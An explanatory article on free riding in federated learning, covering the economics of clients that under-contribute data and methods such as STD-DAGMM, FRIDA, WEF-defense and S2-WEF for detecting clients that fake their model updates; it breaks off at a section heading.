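# Detecting and deterring free riders in federated learning

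## What is free riding in federated learning?

In federated learning, several parties train one machine-learning model together while each keeps its own data. The parties, called clients, may be hospitals, banks or mobile phones. A server sends them the model, collects what they return after training, and combines it. The term dates from 2016 and at first referred mainly to phones. Google, for example, trains parts of its Gboard keyboard this way. Hospitals and banks have since taken an interest because privacy law or commercial secrecy often stops them from pooling their records.

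Contributing to federated learning uses a client's own resources, but every client usually receives the finished model regardless of how much work it did. Free riding is taking the model while leaving the work to other clients. Some researchers try to identify free riders from what they send to the server. Others change the incentives, through penalties, payments or the quality of the model returned, so that contributing becomes each client's best choice. The two groups often use "free riding" to mean different behaviour.

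### One round of training

A model of this kind is a long list of numbers, called parameters, which training adjusts to reduce the model's errors. Federated training does this in rounds, and *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) gives a common template. The server first selects the clients for the round, usually all of them if there are only a handful of hospitals, and sends each one the current parameters. Each client runs the model on its own records, adjusts the parameters to reduce the errors on those records, and sends back the change, called its update. (Some systems return the whole adjusted model instead, from which the server can calculate the change because it has the starting parameters.) The server averages the updates, applies the average to the shared model, and sends out the new version to begin the next round. After the last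 round, everyone has the finished model.

The most common averaging rule weights each client by its share of the data, so client i, with mᵢ of the M total records, has weight mᵢ/M. Suppose three hospitals hold 1,000, 3,000 and 6,000 labelled scans, so their weights are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. One parameter starts the round at 0.50. Training moves it to 0.60 at the first hospital, leaves it at 0.50 at the second and moves it to 0.40 at the third. The server's new value is 0.1 × 0.60 + 0.3 × 0.50 + 0.6 × 0.40, or 0.45.

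The weights in that sum are correct only if clients are honest. Ukaye, Abdu-Aguye and colleagues (2026) point out in *Data-Free Contribution Estimation in Federated Learning using Gradient von Neumann Entropy* that each client reports the size of its own dataset. If the first hospital claimed 9,000 scans instead of 1,000, the new value would be about 0.52, and the calculation would not reveal the lie. For this reason, Nakamura (2026) uses a plain average in *Dynamic Free-Rider Detection in Cross-Silo Federated Learning via Simulated Attack Patterns*.

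The server also cannot directly check that a client trained at all, because it receives only a list of numbers and has no access to the client's records or computation.

### Organisations and devices

How much this matters depends on who the clients are. In the cross-device setting, they are phones or other personal devices. Avent and colleagues estimate that there could be as many as ten billion of them, of which the server might use 50 to 5,000 in a round. Each device will probably take part only once in training a given model. Five per cent or more of the devices in a round drop out before they finish, and the server cannot address a particular device by name. In the cross-silo setting, the clients are organisations, typically between 2 and 100. The server can identify each one, and they are nearly always available and can take part in every round, so the server can compare what a hospital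 sent in round 3 with what it sent in round 40.

The motives also differ. A company that wants a better keyboard can recruit phone users and pay them if necessary. Tang, Peng and Wong (2024), in *A Blockchain-Empowered Incentive Mechanism for Cross-Silo Federated Learning*, observe that a cross-silo project may have no such outside buyer, because the organisations train the model for their own use. Some of them may also compete for the same customers, and a bank may hesitate to spend money on a fraud detector that its rival will receive for less.

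There is little evidence on how cross-silo projects run in practice. For *Research in Collaborative Learning Does Not Serve Cross-Silo Federated Learning in Practice*, Kuo, Yadav and Smith (2025) interviewed 21 people with experience of such work in healthcare, finance and research. All of them described projects among organisations with established relationships and legal contracts. When discussing differences between clients' data, many were concerned about volume. They saw this as a matter of fairness, because a client with less data gets more out of the shared model than it puts in.

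### Why the shared model resembles a public good

Economists call something a public good, such as street lighting, when one person's use of it doesn't reduce what is left for others and nobody can stop others from using it. Tang and colleagues argue that the shared model has both properties. One hospital's copy takes nothing away from another's. The server also has to send the current model to every client in every round, because the clients cannot train without it. A client that does little work therefore still gets the model everyone else trained.

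The shared model closely resembles a public good, but not exactly. Street lighting can't easily be withheld from one passerby, but a server that sends every client the same model does so only by convention. It could give a worse model to a client that contributed little. *Mechanisms that Incentivize Data Sharing in Federated Learning* (Karimireddy, Guo and Jordan, 2022) proposes this, calling it accuracy shaping. One client's use of the model can also make it less valuable to another. Copying a fraud detector costs almost nothing, but a bank that alone has one loses its advantage once its competitors have it too. Still, under standard practice the model is close enough to a public good that we can expect the usual problem, which is that people leave it to others to provide.

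### Faked updates and under-contribution

Security researchers and economists have both studied this trouble, and they have studied different clients.

*Free-riders in Federated Learning* (Lin, Du and Liu, 2019) gives the security definition of a free rider, which is a client that fakes its update and presents it as the result of training on local data. The client may fill the update with random numbers, or subtract one recent version of the shared model from another and send the difference. It might do this because it has no suitable data, worries about privacy, or wants to save computing power. Most later work on detection, including Nakamura's, keeps this definition.

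In the economic version of free riding, a client chooses how much to contribute. Karimireddy and colleagues give each client a cost c for every data point it produces and an accuracy a(m) that it can reach with m data points. Its net benefit when it works alone is a(m) − c·m. Each additional data point improves accuracy less than the one before, so a client working alone stops when the next point would cost more than it adds. A client is free riding in the economic sense if it joins a federation and produces less than it would alone because the others already supply plenty.

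Suppose a hospital wants a model to find tumours on scans. Labelling the scans is expensive because a radiologist has to label each one. Alone, the hospital would label 10,000, but it joins a federation, sees how much data the other members have, and labels only 2,000. It trains on all 2,000 in every round, follows the protocol and reports the number truthfully. A perfect detector of faked updates would correctly clear the hospital, because its update is genuine. The federation still lacks the other 8,000 scans that the hospital would have labelled on its own.

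| What the hospital does | Is the update faked? | Does it contribute less than the 10,000 scans it would label alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Labels 10,000 scans and trains on them | No | No |
| Labels 2,000, trains on them, reports 2,000 | No | Yes |
| Labels 2,000, trains on them, reports 10,000 | No, but the reported number is false | Yes |
| Labels none and sends invented numbers | Yes | Yes |

The second row is under-contribution, which means training on less data, or with less effort, than the benchmark. The third row is an awkward in-between case, where the client does train but misrepresents its data. *On the Security & Privacy in Federated Learning* (2021), a survey, describes clients that save resources by training on a small dataset while claiming to have a large one. Ukaye and colleagues simulate a similar client, which duplicates a very small amount of data until its dataset looks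 as large as the average.

The security papers take a client's decision not to train as given and study whether the server can detect it. Karimireddy and colleagues instead model how much data clients will send, assuming the data is real. They acknowledge that where data must stay private, a mechanism would also need some way to stop clients submitting fake data.

There is also no agreed benchmark for contributing too little, so calling a client a free rider requires stating what it should have contributed. *Incentivizing Data Contribution in Cross-Silo Federated Learning* (2022) uses the term for clients that contribute no data. Tang and colleagues set a far stricter standard, under which an organisation is a free rider if it devotes less computing capacity to training than would be best for the group as a whole. An organisation could devote as much capacity as it would if it trained alone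 and still fall short of that. A small contribution is not necessarily free riding. For example, a rural clinic that owns 500 scans and trains on all of them contributes little but withholds nothing, although it may be the sort of client that Kuo and colleagues' interviewees complained about.

### Free riders, saboteurs and clients that stop part-way

Free riding is also different from poisoning, in which a client sends harmful updates or trains on corrupted data to damage the model. A poisoner might relabel pictures of stop signs as speed limits so that a self-driving car misreads them. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues, 2025) classes poisoning as malicious and free riding as exploitative. A free rider wants the model to be good because it joined to get the model. Nakamura relies on this when he assumes that free riders make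 up fewer than half the clients, because with a majority of free riders the model would probably not improve and they would gain nothing worthwhile by joining.

Free riding and sabotage have different aims but can have similar effects. A free rider that submits random numbers dilutes the honest updates in the average. The damage may be slight, though. In *Free-rider Attacks on Model Aggregation in Federated Learning*, Fraboni, Vidal and Lorenzi (2020) found similar final accuracy with and without free riders in their experiments. The difference in aim matters more for deterrence than for detection, because a client that wants the model should fear losing it more than a saboteur would.

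Some clients free ride in every round, while others do so only in some. Lin and colleagues assumed the first kind, the static free rider, reasoning that a client with no data cannot train in any round. Nakamura adds the dynamic free rider, which trains honestly at first and fakes its updates later, perhaps off and on. During a long collaboration, a client may switch because its budget shrinks, its priorities change, or a partner becomes a competitor. A strategic client may also train in the early rounds to look honest.

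Whether a client has data is separate from when it stops using them. Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues distinguish clients that lack data or computing power from clients that have both and hold them back. A client could hold back from the first round, so it need not be dynamic. A client can also reduce its contribution partway through training without faking anything. The hospital in the example might label 10,000 scans in the first year and then train on a tenth of them in the second. Nakamura mentions clients that reduce their contribution as part of his motivation, but every attack he tests involves a faked update.

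### The terms of the economic argument

Predicting what a client will do requires an assumption about how it decides. Hewa Kaluannakkage and Buyya (2025), in *Incentive-Based Federated Learning*, distinguish obedient participants, who follow the protocol regardless of their own interest, from rational ones, who depart from it when doing so benefits them. They consider it unrealistic to expect every participant to be obedient. The economic papers assume rational clients and borrow four terms from game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

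A mechanism is a set of rules, announced in advance, that determines what each client receives or pays based on what it contributes or reports. "Label at least 5,000 scans or receive no model" is a mechanism, and so is the standard practice of sending the full model to every client. Announcing the rules first lets them influence how much clients decide to contribute.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which no client can gain by changing only its own choice. Two hospitals that each label 5,000 scans are in equilibrium if neither would benefit from labeling a different number while the other stays at 5,000. An equilibrium can still be a bad outcome, because both hospitals might prefer that each label 10,000 even though neither will do so alone.

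Individual rationality is the condition that joining a federation leaves a client at least as well off as training alone. A federation fails this condition if it gives a hospital a model with 88 per cent accuracy when the hospital could have reached 90 per cent by training on its own scans. Karimireddy and colleagues note that the standard practice easily meets the condition, because the combined data are never fewer than a client's own. But the condition only concerns whether clients benefit from joining, so a federation can meet it even if some clients contribute nothing.

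A mechanism is truthful if no client gains by misreporting private information such as its costs. A server that reimburses whatever cost a hospital reports is not using a truthful mechanism, because a hospital that spends $2 on each label gains by reporting $5.

Detection means deciding from the available evidence which clients are free riders. Deterrence means arranging consequences so that a client gets a smaller net benefit from free riding than from contributing. Detecting the hospital with 2,000 scans is trivial if the server knows the benchmark of 10,000, because the hospital reported its number truthfully. Under the standard practice, however, the hospital still receives the full model, which leaves open whether identifying free riders changes what clients choose to do.

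## Why does contributing nothing pay?

When a server sends every client the same model, a client that stops collecting data saves the whole cost of collection and loses only a little accuracy. Karimireddy and colleagues showed that if every client in their model of standard federated learning acts on this incentive, only the one with the lowest costs collects any data, and it collects as much as it would alone. The others contribute nothing and still receive the resulting model.

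### What a client collects alone

The argument starts with a client outside any federation. The client collects m* data points, the number that maximizes its net benefit, a(m) − c·m.

Karimireddy and colleagues model the accuracy from m data points as a(m) = A − 2√(k/m), a simplified form of a standard bound on how well a model handles examples it has not seen. A is the best accuracy the task allows, and k measures the task's difficulty. When m is so small that the formula is negative, they count the accuracy as zero. One more data point adds √k/m^(3/2) to the accuracy, and setting that equal to c gives m* = k^(1/3)/c^(2/3).

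Ten hospitals, for example, might all want the same diagnostic model. If A is 0.95 and k is 1, m records give an accuracy of 0.95 − 2/√m. Each record costs 0.001 in the same units as accuracy, so a record is worth collecting only if it raises accuracy by at least a tenth of a percentage point. A real model would need far more records, but small numbers keep the arithmetic easy. Working alone, each hospital collects 100 records and reaches an accuracy of 0.75 at a cost of 0.1, for a net benefit of 0.65.

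### Ten hospitals, one model

Now the hospitals form a federation. If each of the ten still collects 100 records, the model trains on 1,000, its accuracy rises to 0.887, and each hospital nets 0.787, more than it would alone.

But suppose one hospital stops collecting records. The model learns from the remaining 900, and its accuracy slips to 0.883. The hospital gives up about 0.003 in accuracy to save 0.1 in costs, so it nets 0.883, a gain of 0.097. The other nine hospitals have the same incentive to stop.

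If every hospital contributed nothing, there would be no model, and any one of them would do better to go back to collecting 100 records. So this isn't a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by not cooperating whatever the others do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* likewise notes that someone may avoid paying for a police force that millions support, yet join a local patrol if there is no police force. The hospitals are in equilibrium when they have 100 records in total.

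| What the hospitals do | Total records | Accuracy | Net benefit per hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each trains alone on 100 | 100 each, not shared | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| All ten supply 100 | 1,000 | 0.887 | 0.787 |
| Nine supply 100, one supplies none | 900 | 0.883 | 0.883 for the free rider, 0.783 for the rest |
| Equilibrium: one supplies 100 | 100 | 0.75 | 0.65 for the supplier, 0.75 for the rest |
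| Equilibrium: each supplies 10 | 100 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Best for the group, split equally | 464 | 0.857 | 0.811 |

Karimireddy and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic free riding. "Catastrophic" describes the amount of data collected better than it describes the hospitals' finances. The ten hospitals end up with a model no more accurate than one could have trained by itself. But no hospital is worse off than it would be training alone, and most are better off because the group no longer collects ten separate sets of records. They do miss the further gain from a better model.

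The table also shows why the choice of benchmark matters, because supplying 100 records each is more than the hospitals' combined interests justify. With 1,000 records in use, one more improves accuracy by about 0.00003 for each of ten hospitals, or 0.0003 in all, but costs 0.001. Karimireddy and colleagues nevertheless aim for as much data as possible, arguing that this will probably benefit society most in the long run. Patients, for example, gain from accuracy that the hospitals would not pay for.

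### Why the cheapest client does all the work

The proof depends on how a client responds to data that others supply. Suppose the others supply S records and one client adds m, for a total of T. The client's net benefit is a(T) − c·m, which equals a(T) − c·T + c·S. The client can't control S, so it prefers the same total it would have chosen alone and collects only the records still missing. If the others supply 60 records, a hospital in the example adds 40. If they supply 100 or more, it adds none.

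Clients with different costs aim for different totals. Suppose one hospital pays 0.001 per record and the other nine pay 0.00101. The lower-cost hospital still aims for a total of 100 records, but the others would stop at about 99.3. If one of the others did all the collecting, the lower-cost hospital would add the last 0.7 of a record, the other would cut back by the same amount, and they would continue until the lower-cost hospital was supplying all 100. None of the other nine would then want to add anything, so a cost difference of one per cent is enough to put the whole burden on one hospital. With exactly equal costs, the total is still 100, but any split of it is an equilibrium.

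Karimireddy and colleagues apply this to a law requiring makers of self-driving cars to share their driving data. Under the theorem, the companies would collect less data, and each would end up using almost the same amount as before. Lawmakers might expect each company to use more, since it could train on everyone's data as well as its own.

Economists knew of this pattern before federated learning existed. *System Reliability and Free Riding* (Varian, 2004) studies programmers and administrators whose combined effort keeps a computer system running. Whoever has the highest ratio of benefit to cost does all the work. A hospital would therefore collect all the records if it valued accuracy twice as much as its partners, or if it could collect records at half the price. Varian also showed that adding identical participants raises the ideal total effort but leaves the equilibrium total unchanged.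 With 1,000 hospitals in the example, the equilibrium would still be 100 records, but the best total for the group would be 10,000.

The result doesn't depend on one particular accuracy curve, either. *FACT or Fiction* (Bornstein, Mohamed and colleagues, 2024) derives the benefit of data from a bound on how closely training approaches a good solution. Its formula for the amount a client collects alone is different, but a client in a federation still collects that amount minus whatever the others supply.

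### Tasks that no client would attempt alone

Federated learning is supposed to help most when a task is too expensive for any one organisation. Standard sharing does not help there. At its best choice, a client working alone nets A − 3(kc)^(1/3), which is positive only if c is below A³/(27k). For the hospitals the cutoff is about 0.032 per record. (Karimireddy and colleagues print A³/(3k), apparently a slip. That would put the cutoff at 0.286, yet a hospital paying 0.1 would already spend far more than it gained. They also give the dataset at which accuracy rises above zero as 4A²/k, where their formula implies 4k/A², or about 4.4 records here.)

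Suppose each record costs 0.04 to collect. No hospital would start alone, because even collecting the best number of records for one hospital, eight or nine, would cost more than the resulting model was worth. Together, ten hospitals could collect 40 records, get an accuracy of about 0.63 and net 0.47 each. But if one hospital's cost per record is even slightly lower than the others', only that hospital could be collecting at equilibrium. It would do so at a loss, so it stops, and nobody collects anything. If costs are exactly equal, there is also an equilibrium in which the hospitals share the cost of eight or nine records, which is better than none but far short of 40.

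When no one contributes to a project, there is no model to benefit from. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes such a case as one where "there is a free rider problem but no free riding". A server looking for free riders would find none. Karimireddy and colleagues show that accuracy shaping could rescue some of these projects, although an equilibrium in which no one contributes data remains possible.

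### Taking part or sitting out

Some clients choose only whether to contribute, not how much. *Free-Rider Games for Federated Learning with Selfish Clients in NextG Wireless Networks* (Sagduyu, 2022) studies radio sensors that either take part in training or sit out; none fakes an update. Taking part uses energy, much of it for sending updates. A sensor that sits out saves this energy and still receives the model, because the server broadcasts it over the air.

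In his example with two clients, the model is 50 per cent accurate if neither takes part, 80 per cent if one does and 90 per cent if both do. Both take part when the cost of doing so is below 0.1, and neither does when it is above 0.3. Between those costs, one client can take part while the other free rides, but the game doesn't determine which. There is also an equilibrium in which both decide at random, each free riding with probability 5(c − 0.1), where c is the cost. At a cost of 0.2, each free rides half the time, and nobody trains a quarter of the time.

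At a cost of 0.3, the probability of free riding reaches one and the two clients' combined net payoff is 1.0. Sagduyu calculates that this is 18 per cent below the best they could do, but he considers only plans in which both clients use the same probability. If they agreed that exactly one of them would contribute, their combined payoff would be 1.3, and 1.0 is 23 per cent below that.

He then replaced the invented accuracies with those of a small neural network that learned to tell two types of radio signal apart, using 1,000 samples per client. Free riding again rose with the cost, and also with the number of clients. The total net benefit fell short of the best common plan by at most 18 per cent with two clients and 25 per cent with three. With twenty clients, the shortfall was 13 per cent at a cost of 0.15 and 22 per cent at 0.25.

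The clients in these simulations settled into the equilibrium without knowing each other's costs or benefits. Sagduyu had two or three of them watch how often the others free rode and choose their best response. This makes the prediction more plausible, but he measured only the accuracies. The clients' behaviour follows from the assumption that they maximise their net benefit, not from choices made by real sensor operators.

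### Rising costs and limited data

The claim that only one client contributes depends heavily on a constant cost per record. This assumption is reasonable for the sensors Bornstein and colleagues have in mind, which use about the same power for every sample. It is less reasonable for a hospital whose radiologist can label a few scans between appointments but needs overtime pay to label hundreds.

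Suppose that collecting m records costs 0.000005·m², so each record costs more than the last. Alone, a hospital still collects 100. In a federation of ten, each collects about 25, because the first few records cost little enough to be worth adding even when others contribute. The total is 251 records and the accuracy is 0.82, well above the 0.75 that each hospital would get alone. Each still contributes less than the roughly 63 records that would be best for the group, but all of them contribute, and each is better off than it would be alone.

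Limits on how much data each client can contribute also spread contributions across clients. *Incentive-Aware Federated Averaging with Performance Guarantees under Strategic Participation* (2026) includes a minimum and a maximum contribution for each client. If the hospital with the lowest costs has only 60 patients with the disease, the hospital with the next lowest costs has a reason to supply most of the other 40 records. These changes affect who contributes and how much, but they don't remove the basic incentive to cut back. *Incentives in Federated Learning* (Murhekar, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) shows that an equilibrium exists under mild assumptions about benefits and costs, so the analysis doesn't require a constant cost.

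### When a client's own data matter most

Karimireddy and colleagues also assume that every record is equally useful to every client, which they call a significant limitation. The assumption holds if clients are labelling parts of the same public dataset, but not if they are hospitals with different patients.

In *Incentives in Federated Learning with Heterogeneous Agents*, Procaccia, Shao and Shapira (2025) tested how well other clients' data can substitute for a client's own. They trained models on FEMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters, keeping the training set the same size but varying the share that came from one client. The model's error on that client's data fell as the share rose, so the client's own records were more useful to it than records from others.

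This weakens the incentive to free ride. *Understanding Federated Learning Through the Lens of Mechanism Design* (Alkarmi, Chen and Liu, 2026) represents the difference with weights. A client's own record counts as 1, and another client's record counts as more or less depending on its relevance. In the ten-hospital example, with the original constant cost, suppose a record from another hospital is worth a fraction w of one's own. Each hospital then collects 100/(1 + 9w) records, which is about 18 if w is 0.5 and 53 if w is 0.1. When w is below 1 and costs are equal, there is no longer an equilibrium in which one hospital collects all the records.

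Yet accuracy stays at 0.75 for every hospital, whatever the value of w, because each still stops collecting when its own records and the discounted records of others are together worth 100 of its own. At w = 0.5 the hospitals net 0.73 each, but they could net 0.78 if each collected 57 records. Complete free riding can also return when costs differ. A hospital that pays twice as much per record would stop at 63 if it worked alone, so it collects nothing if a partner has 100 records and each is worth at least 0.63 of one of its own.

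The amount of free riding to expect therefore depends on how much the clients' needs overlap. In *Evaluating and Incentivizing Diverse Data Contributions in Collaborative Learning*, Huang, Karimireddy and Jordan (2023) consider national cancer registries, each mainly responsible for its own population. Data from a similar population elsewhere give a registry free information and change what it chooses to collect. The paper finds that clients with different data may still free ride excessively.

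When clients' data differ, free riding can even increase the total number of labels the group needs. In an example from Procaccia and colleagues, Alice and Bob need a model that handles two kinds of case, and each mostly sees a different kind. Suppose 2 per cent of Alice's cases are of Bob's usual kind, and 2 per cent of Bob's are of hers. Both want at most 1 per cent error, with 95 per cent confidence. If each labels one case, they will probably cover both kinds, and two labels are enough. If Bob labels nothing, Alice must label about 149 cases to be 95 per cent sure of including one of his kind. Both arrangements are equilibria, because Bob has no reason to label anything once Alice has done the work. Procaccia and colleagues also construct cases with no equilibrium unless clients randomise, and others where even the best equilibrium requires far more labels than cooperation would.

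Another client's data may also do harm, for instance when hospitals record patients under different clinical protocols. Suppose each outside record cancelled out a twentieth of one of a hospital's own records. A hospital in the federation would then have to collect 182 records to reach the accuracy it gets alone with 100, so it would do better to leave. The guarantee that standard sharing makes nobody worse off holds only if extra data never hurts.

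### Clients that want more than accuracy

The model also assumes that the value a client gets rises steadily with accuracy and depends on nothing else. A minimum accuracy requirement would change the result. Suppose a regulator will not license the hospitals' model below 0.85 accuracy, which takes 400 records. If each of the ten hospitals supplies 40, one that drops out leaves all of them, including itself, without a usable model. It does better to stay, for a net benefit of 0.81. One hospital supplying all 400 records is also an equilibrium, so the requirement makes it possible, but not certain, that the hospitals will share the work.

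Competition between clients, such as rival banks, gives them a reason to hold back beyond the cost of data. Clients may still contribute because they care about fairness or expect their partners to retaliate in later projects if they don't. But Karimireddy and colleagues point out that people who would happily contribute become less willing when they merely suspect that others are free riding.

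## How are free riders detected, and how reliably?

Research on detection deals with clients that fake their updates, unlike the economic models, where clients only choose how much data to supply. Because the server can't watch a client train, it has to look for differences between faked updates and real ones. The best recent detector caught nearly all the fakes in its published tests, though the tests were small and it sometimes flagged honest clients.

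### How clients fake an update

Lin and colleagues named the problem in 2019. The simplest way to fake an update is to return the received model unchanged, which amounts to sending zeros. Another is to send noise, either alone or added to the received model. The most convincing fakes reuse the difference between the last two shared models, which looks much like an honest update because it is roughly the average of what all the clients sent in the previous round.

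Some free riders are easy to catch. The server can check whether a returned model is identical to the one it sent, and two clients that reuse the same change will submit identical updates. Clients can hide both signs by adding noise, so a useful detector has to handle these methods combined with noise.

The server can't rely on a drop in model quality to reveal free riders. *Free-rider Attacks on Model Aggregation in Federated Learning*, by Fraboni, Vidal and Lorenzi, proves that when free riders return the received model, training still converges, on average, to the model the honest clients would have produced without them. The returned copies pull the average back towards the previous model, so each round makes less progress towards the same result. Suppose a parameter starts at 0.50 and the honest clients send back 0.40 in every round. Without free riders, it would reach 0.40 in one round.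 If free riders have half the weight in the average, it moves to 0.45, then 0.425, then about 0.413. If they have nine tenths of the weight, it is still at about 0.435 after ten rounds.

The proof also covers free riders that add noise. The noise doesn't change the expected result, but it makes the final model vary more between runs, and the variation grows with the amount of data the free riders claim to have. Because the proof relies on a simplified description of training, Fraboni and colleagues also ran experiments with five honest clients on image and text models. Five free riders slowed training slightly. With 45, training was too slow to converge before the rounds ran out, although accuracy was similar because it had levelled off early.

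### Looking for unusual updates

Lin and colleagues' detector, STD-DAGMM, looks for updates that are unlike the rest. The server puts the numbers in each client's update into one list and trains an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input and tries to rebuild it, on these lists. The autoencoder should rebuild common patterns more accurately than odd ones. For each client, the server combines the compressed list, two measures of how far the rebuilt list differs from the original, and the standard deviation of the original numbers, which measures their spread, into a summary. It then fits a combination of bell curves to the summaries and gives each client a score, called its energy, which is higher for less likely summaries.

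Lin and colleagues chose this design because simpler ones failed. When they used an autoencoder alone, one free rider had the smallest rebuilding error of any client, perhaps because its random numbers were so close together that the network could easily memorise them. DAGMM, an existing method that includes everything above except the standard deviation, caught the random numbers but missed some reused changes. Those changes had an unusually small standard deviation, so Lin and colleagues added it as another clue. Standard deviation alone wasn't enough either, because in some tests the free rider's was about the same as everyone else's in the early rounds.

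The detector was tested with 100 clients, one free rider and a small network that reads handwritten digits. The free rider had the highest energy both early in training and near the end, whether the clients had similar data or most of them had images of only one digit. But with 20 free riders, no cutoff separated all of them from the honest clients. Performance kept falling as the number of free riders rose, which makes sense for a method that looks for rare patterns.

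Free riders were easier to detect when clients took part in only some of the rounds, a privacy measure. A free rider's last two models were then several rounds apart, so the difference between them was too large to pass for an update from one round of training. STD-DAGMM caught all 20 free riders in this setting.

### Looking for traces of training

*FRIDA* (Recasens, Horváth and colleagues, 2024) looks for direct evidence that a client trained. It uses techniques from privacy attacks, which extract information about a model's training data.

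A membership inference attack works out whether a particular record was in the training data. To use it, the server sends every client the same 100 labelled examples, choosing new ones each round, and asks the clients to train on them after training on their own data. The server can then check the results in two ways:

- **Error test.** The server runs each client's model on the examples. A client that trained on them should make smaller errors than one that didn't.
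- **Direction test.** The server calculates how training on each example would change the model, and measures how closely the client's update points the same way. It repeats this with examples that it didn't send. If the update is no closer to the examples it sent than to the others, the client probably didn't train on them.

A property inference attack estimates a general feature of the training data, in this case the mix of labels. A client's changes to the last layer of an image classifier roughly indicate how many examples of each class it used. One test flags clients whose estimated mix changes much more or much less between rounds than other clients' mixes do. Noise produces an estimate of equal amounts of every class, and a reused change produces the average mix of all the clients, so a second test flags a client whose mix is too close to a blend of those two. These tests require no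 extra work from clients, but they may reveal private information, such as how common each disease is among a hospital's patients.

Recasens and colleagues report their results as F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of flagged clients that are free riders) and recall (the share of free riders that the detector flags). F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so it is 1 for a perfect detector and low if either measure is low. Suppose a client free rides in 98 rounds out of 100, and a detector flags it all 98 times but flags an honest client in each of the other two rounds. Precision is then 0.98, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.99. The percentage of correct decisions would be a misleading measure. If one client in ten is a free rider, a detector that never flags anyone is right 90 per cent of the time, but its F1 counts as zero.

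The main tests used CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, and had eight clients, one or two of them free riders. With one free rider and similar data across clients, the four tests scored between 0.84 and 0.94, which was little better than the 0.86 from simply measuring the size of each update. With very unequal data, their scores fell to between 0.20 and 0.66. The label-mix tests did better on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes and so gives the server a more detailed mix to examine. On that dataset, the individuality test scored 1.00 even with very unequal data, but the direction test scored 0.11.

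The direction test did best in a larger federation of 100 clients with similar data. It scored at least 0.90 whether there were 10, 20 or 40 free riders, while STD-DAGMM scored no more than 0.05 with 40. This is because the direction test judges each client separately, so adding free riders doesn't make any one of them look more normal.

A free rider that trained only on the server's examples passed the direction test, although the error test still caught it. Detection was harder when honest clients added noise to protect their data. Neither test based on the server's examples scored above 0.25, and the label-mix tests scored from 0.16 to 0.98, depending on the fake and the test. Secure aggregation, a cryptographic technique that shows the server only the combined update, would defeat all of these methods unless the system was redesigned. Recasens and colleagues suggest using two servers,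 one that knows who sent each update and another that examines the contents.

### Looking at how often weights change

In *Rethinking the Defense Against Free-rider Attack*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2022) ask each client for a record of how its model's weights, or parameters, change during a round. Their method is called WEF-defense, after "weight evolving frequency". The client keeps a count for each weight in the second-to-last layer. After every pass through its data, it calculates the average size of the changes in that layer and adds one to the count of each weight that changed by more than the average. Training on real data changes some weights a lot and others hardly at all, so the counts form a pattern that is difficult to fake.

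The server compares each client's table with the others' by the distance between them, the similarity of their patterns and the average count. It combines these into a deviation score, flags every client within 0.05 of the highest score, and builds separate models for the flagged and unflagged clients. Because some client always has the highest score, the server flags at least one client in every round, even if they are all honest.

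Chen and colleagues tested ten clients on five datasets, with one, three, five or nine free riders. They reported the best accuracy of the model that the free riders received, rather than F1. On handwritten digits, with one free rider reusing past changes, this accuracy was 98 per cent without a defence and 9.5 per cent with WEF-defense, about the same as guessing. WEF-defense was less effective at predicting whether a bank's customers would take out a deposit, where free riders still got up to 70 per cent and guessing between the two possible answers would get about 50. It took WEF-defense one round to detect free riders who used noise and three to detect those who reused past changes.

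The method worked even with nine free riders, probably because each group gets a separate model built only from its own updates. The free riders therefore get a bad model as long as the server divides the clients correctly, even if it suspects the wrong group.

### Clients that start out honest

WEF-defense adds up each client's tables from all rounds so far. This helps if clients always behave the same way, but if a client trains at first and fakes later, its early tables can hide the fakes. Nakamura had three of ten clients train for two rounds and then start faking. On handwritten digits, WEF-defense's F1 was between 0.17 and 0.41. Using only the current round's table raised F1 for several types of fake, but F1 for reused changes stayed at about 0.2.

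Nakamura's own detector, S2-WEF, takes advantage of the fact that the server also has the past models from which a free rider builds its fake. In each round, the server does the following:

1. It subtracts the previous shared model from the current one and works out what table a client reusing that change would submit.
2. It gives each client a similarity score, which is high if the client's table closely matches this simulated one.
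3. It gives each client a deviation score, as in WEF-defense, but from the current round's tables only.
4. It plots the clients by their two scores and tries to split them into two groups. If the groups aren't clearly separate, it flags nobody. If they are, it treats the group further from the median as suspicious.
5. It flags the suspicious group only if at least half of its members exceed a set limit on one of the scores.

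The two scores catch different fakes. Nakamura devised a fake that uses past changes to imitate a real table, and tested it on census records. The deviation score alone never caught it, while the similarity score caught it 99.6 per cent of the time. With noise, the deviation score caught every fake and the similarity score caught none.

In the main comparison, one of ten clients trained honestly for two rounds and then faked its updates for the rest of the run, which lasted 50 to 100 rounds in total. Nakamura tested five ways of faking updates on MNIST (handwritten digits), Adult (census records), CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with the data split either evenly or unevenly among the clients. He ran each of the 40 resulting settings five times. S2-WEF's mean F1 was at least 0.90 in 39 settings and 0.861 in the other. The table gives some of the scores. For these, WEF-defense used only the WEF tables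 from the current round.

| Data | Fake | STD-DAGMM | WEF-defense | S2-WEF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, even | Reused changes | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.98 |
| Adult, even | Reused changes | 0.08 | 0.39 | 0.99 |
| CIFAR-10, uneven | Reused changes | 0.58 | 0.00 | 0.98 |
| CIFAR-10, uneven | Noise added to the received model | 0.63 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| CIFAR-100, uneven | Reused changes | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

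WEF-defense, one of the older detectors, did well on CIFAR-100, scoring 0.99 in every setting. It would get that score by catching the free rider in all 98 dishonest rounds and flagging an honest client in each of the first two rounds, as its rule requires. STD-DAGMM, another older detector, may have done worse than it should have because Nakamura prepared it on one division of the data and tested it on another.

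S2-WEF scored lowest for noise on unevenly divided census records, where WEF-defense scored 0.98. The low score came from one of the five runs, in which an honest client's table happened to look like the simulated one.

In smaller sets of tests, S2-WEF scored above 0.95 when up to four in ten clients were free riders, and with 5 to 50 clients. It also did well when a different client free rode in each round. Nakamura leaves open whether a client could use its honest rounds to learn what a convincing table looks like. He suggests the server could make this harder by choosing at random which layer the table covers.

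### When honest clients look suspicious

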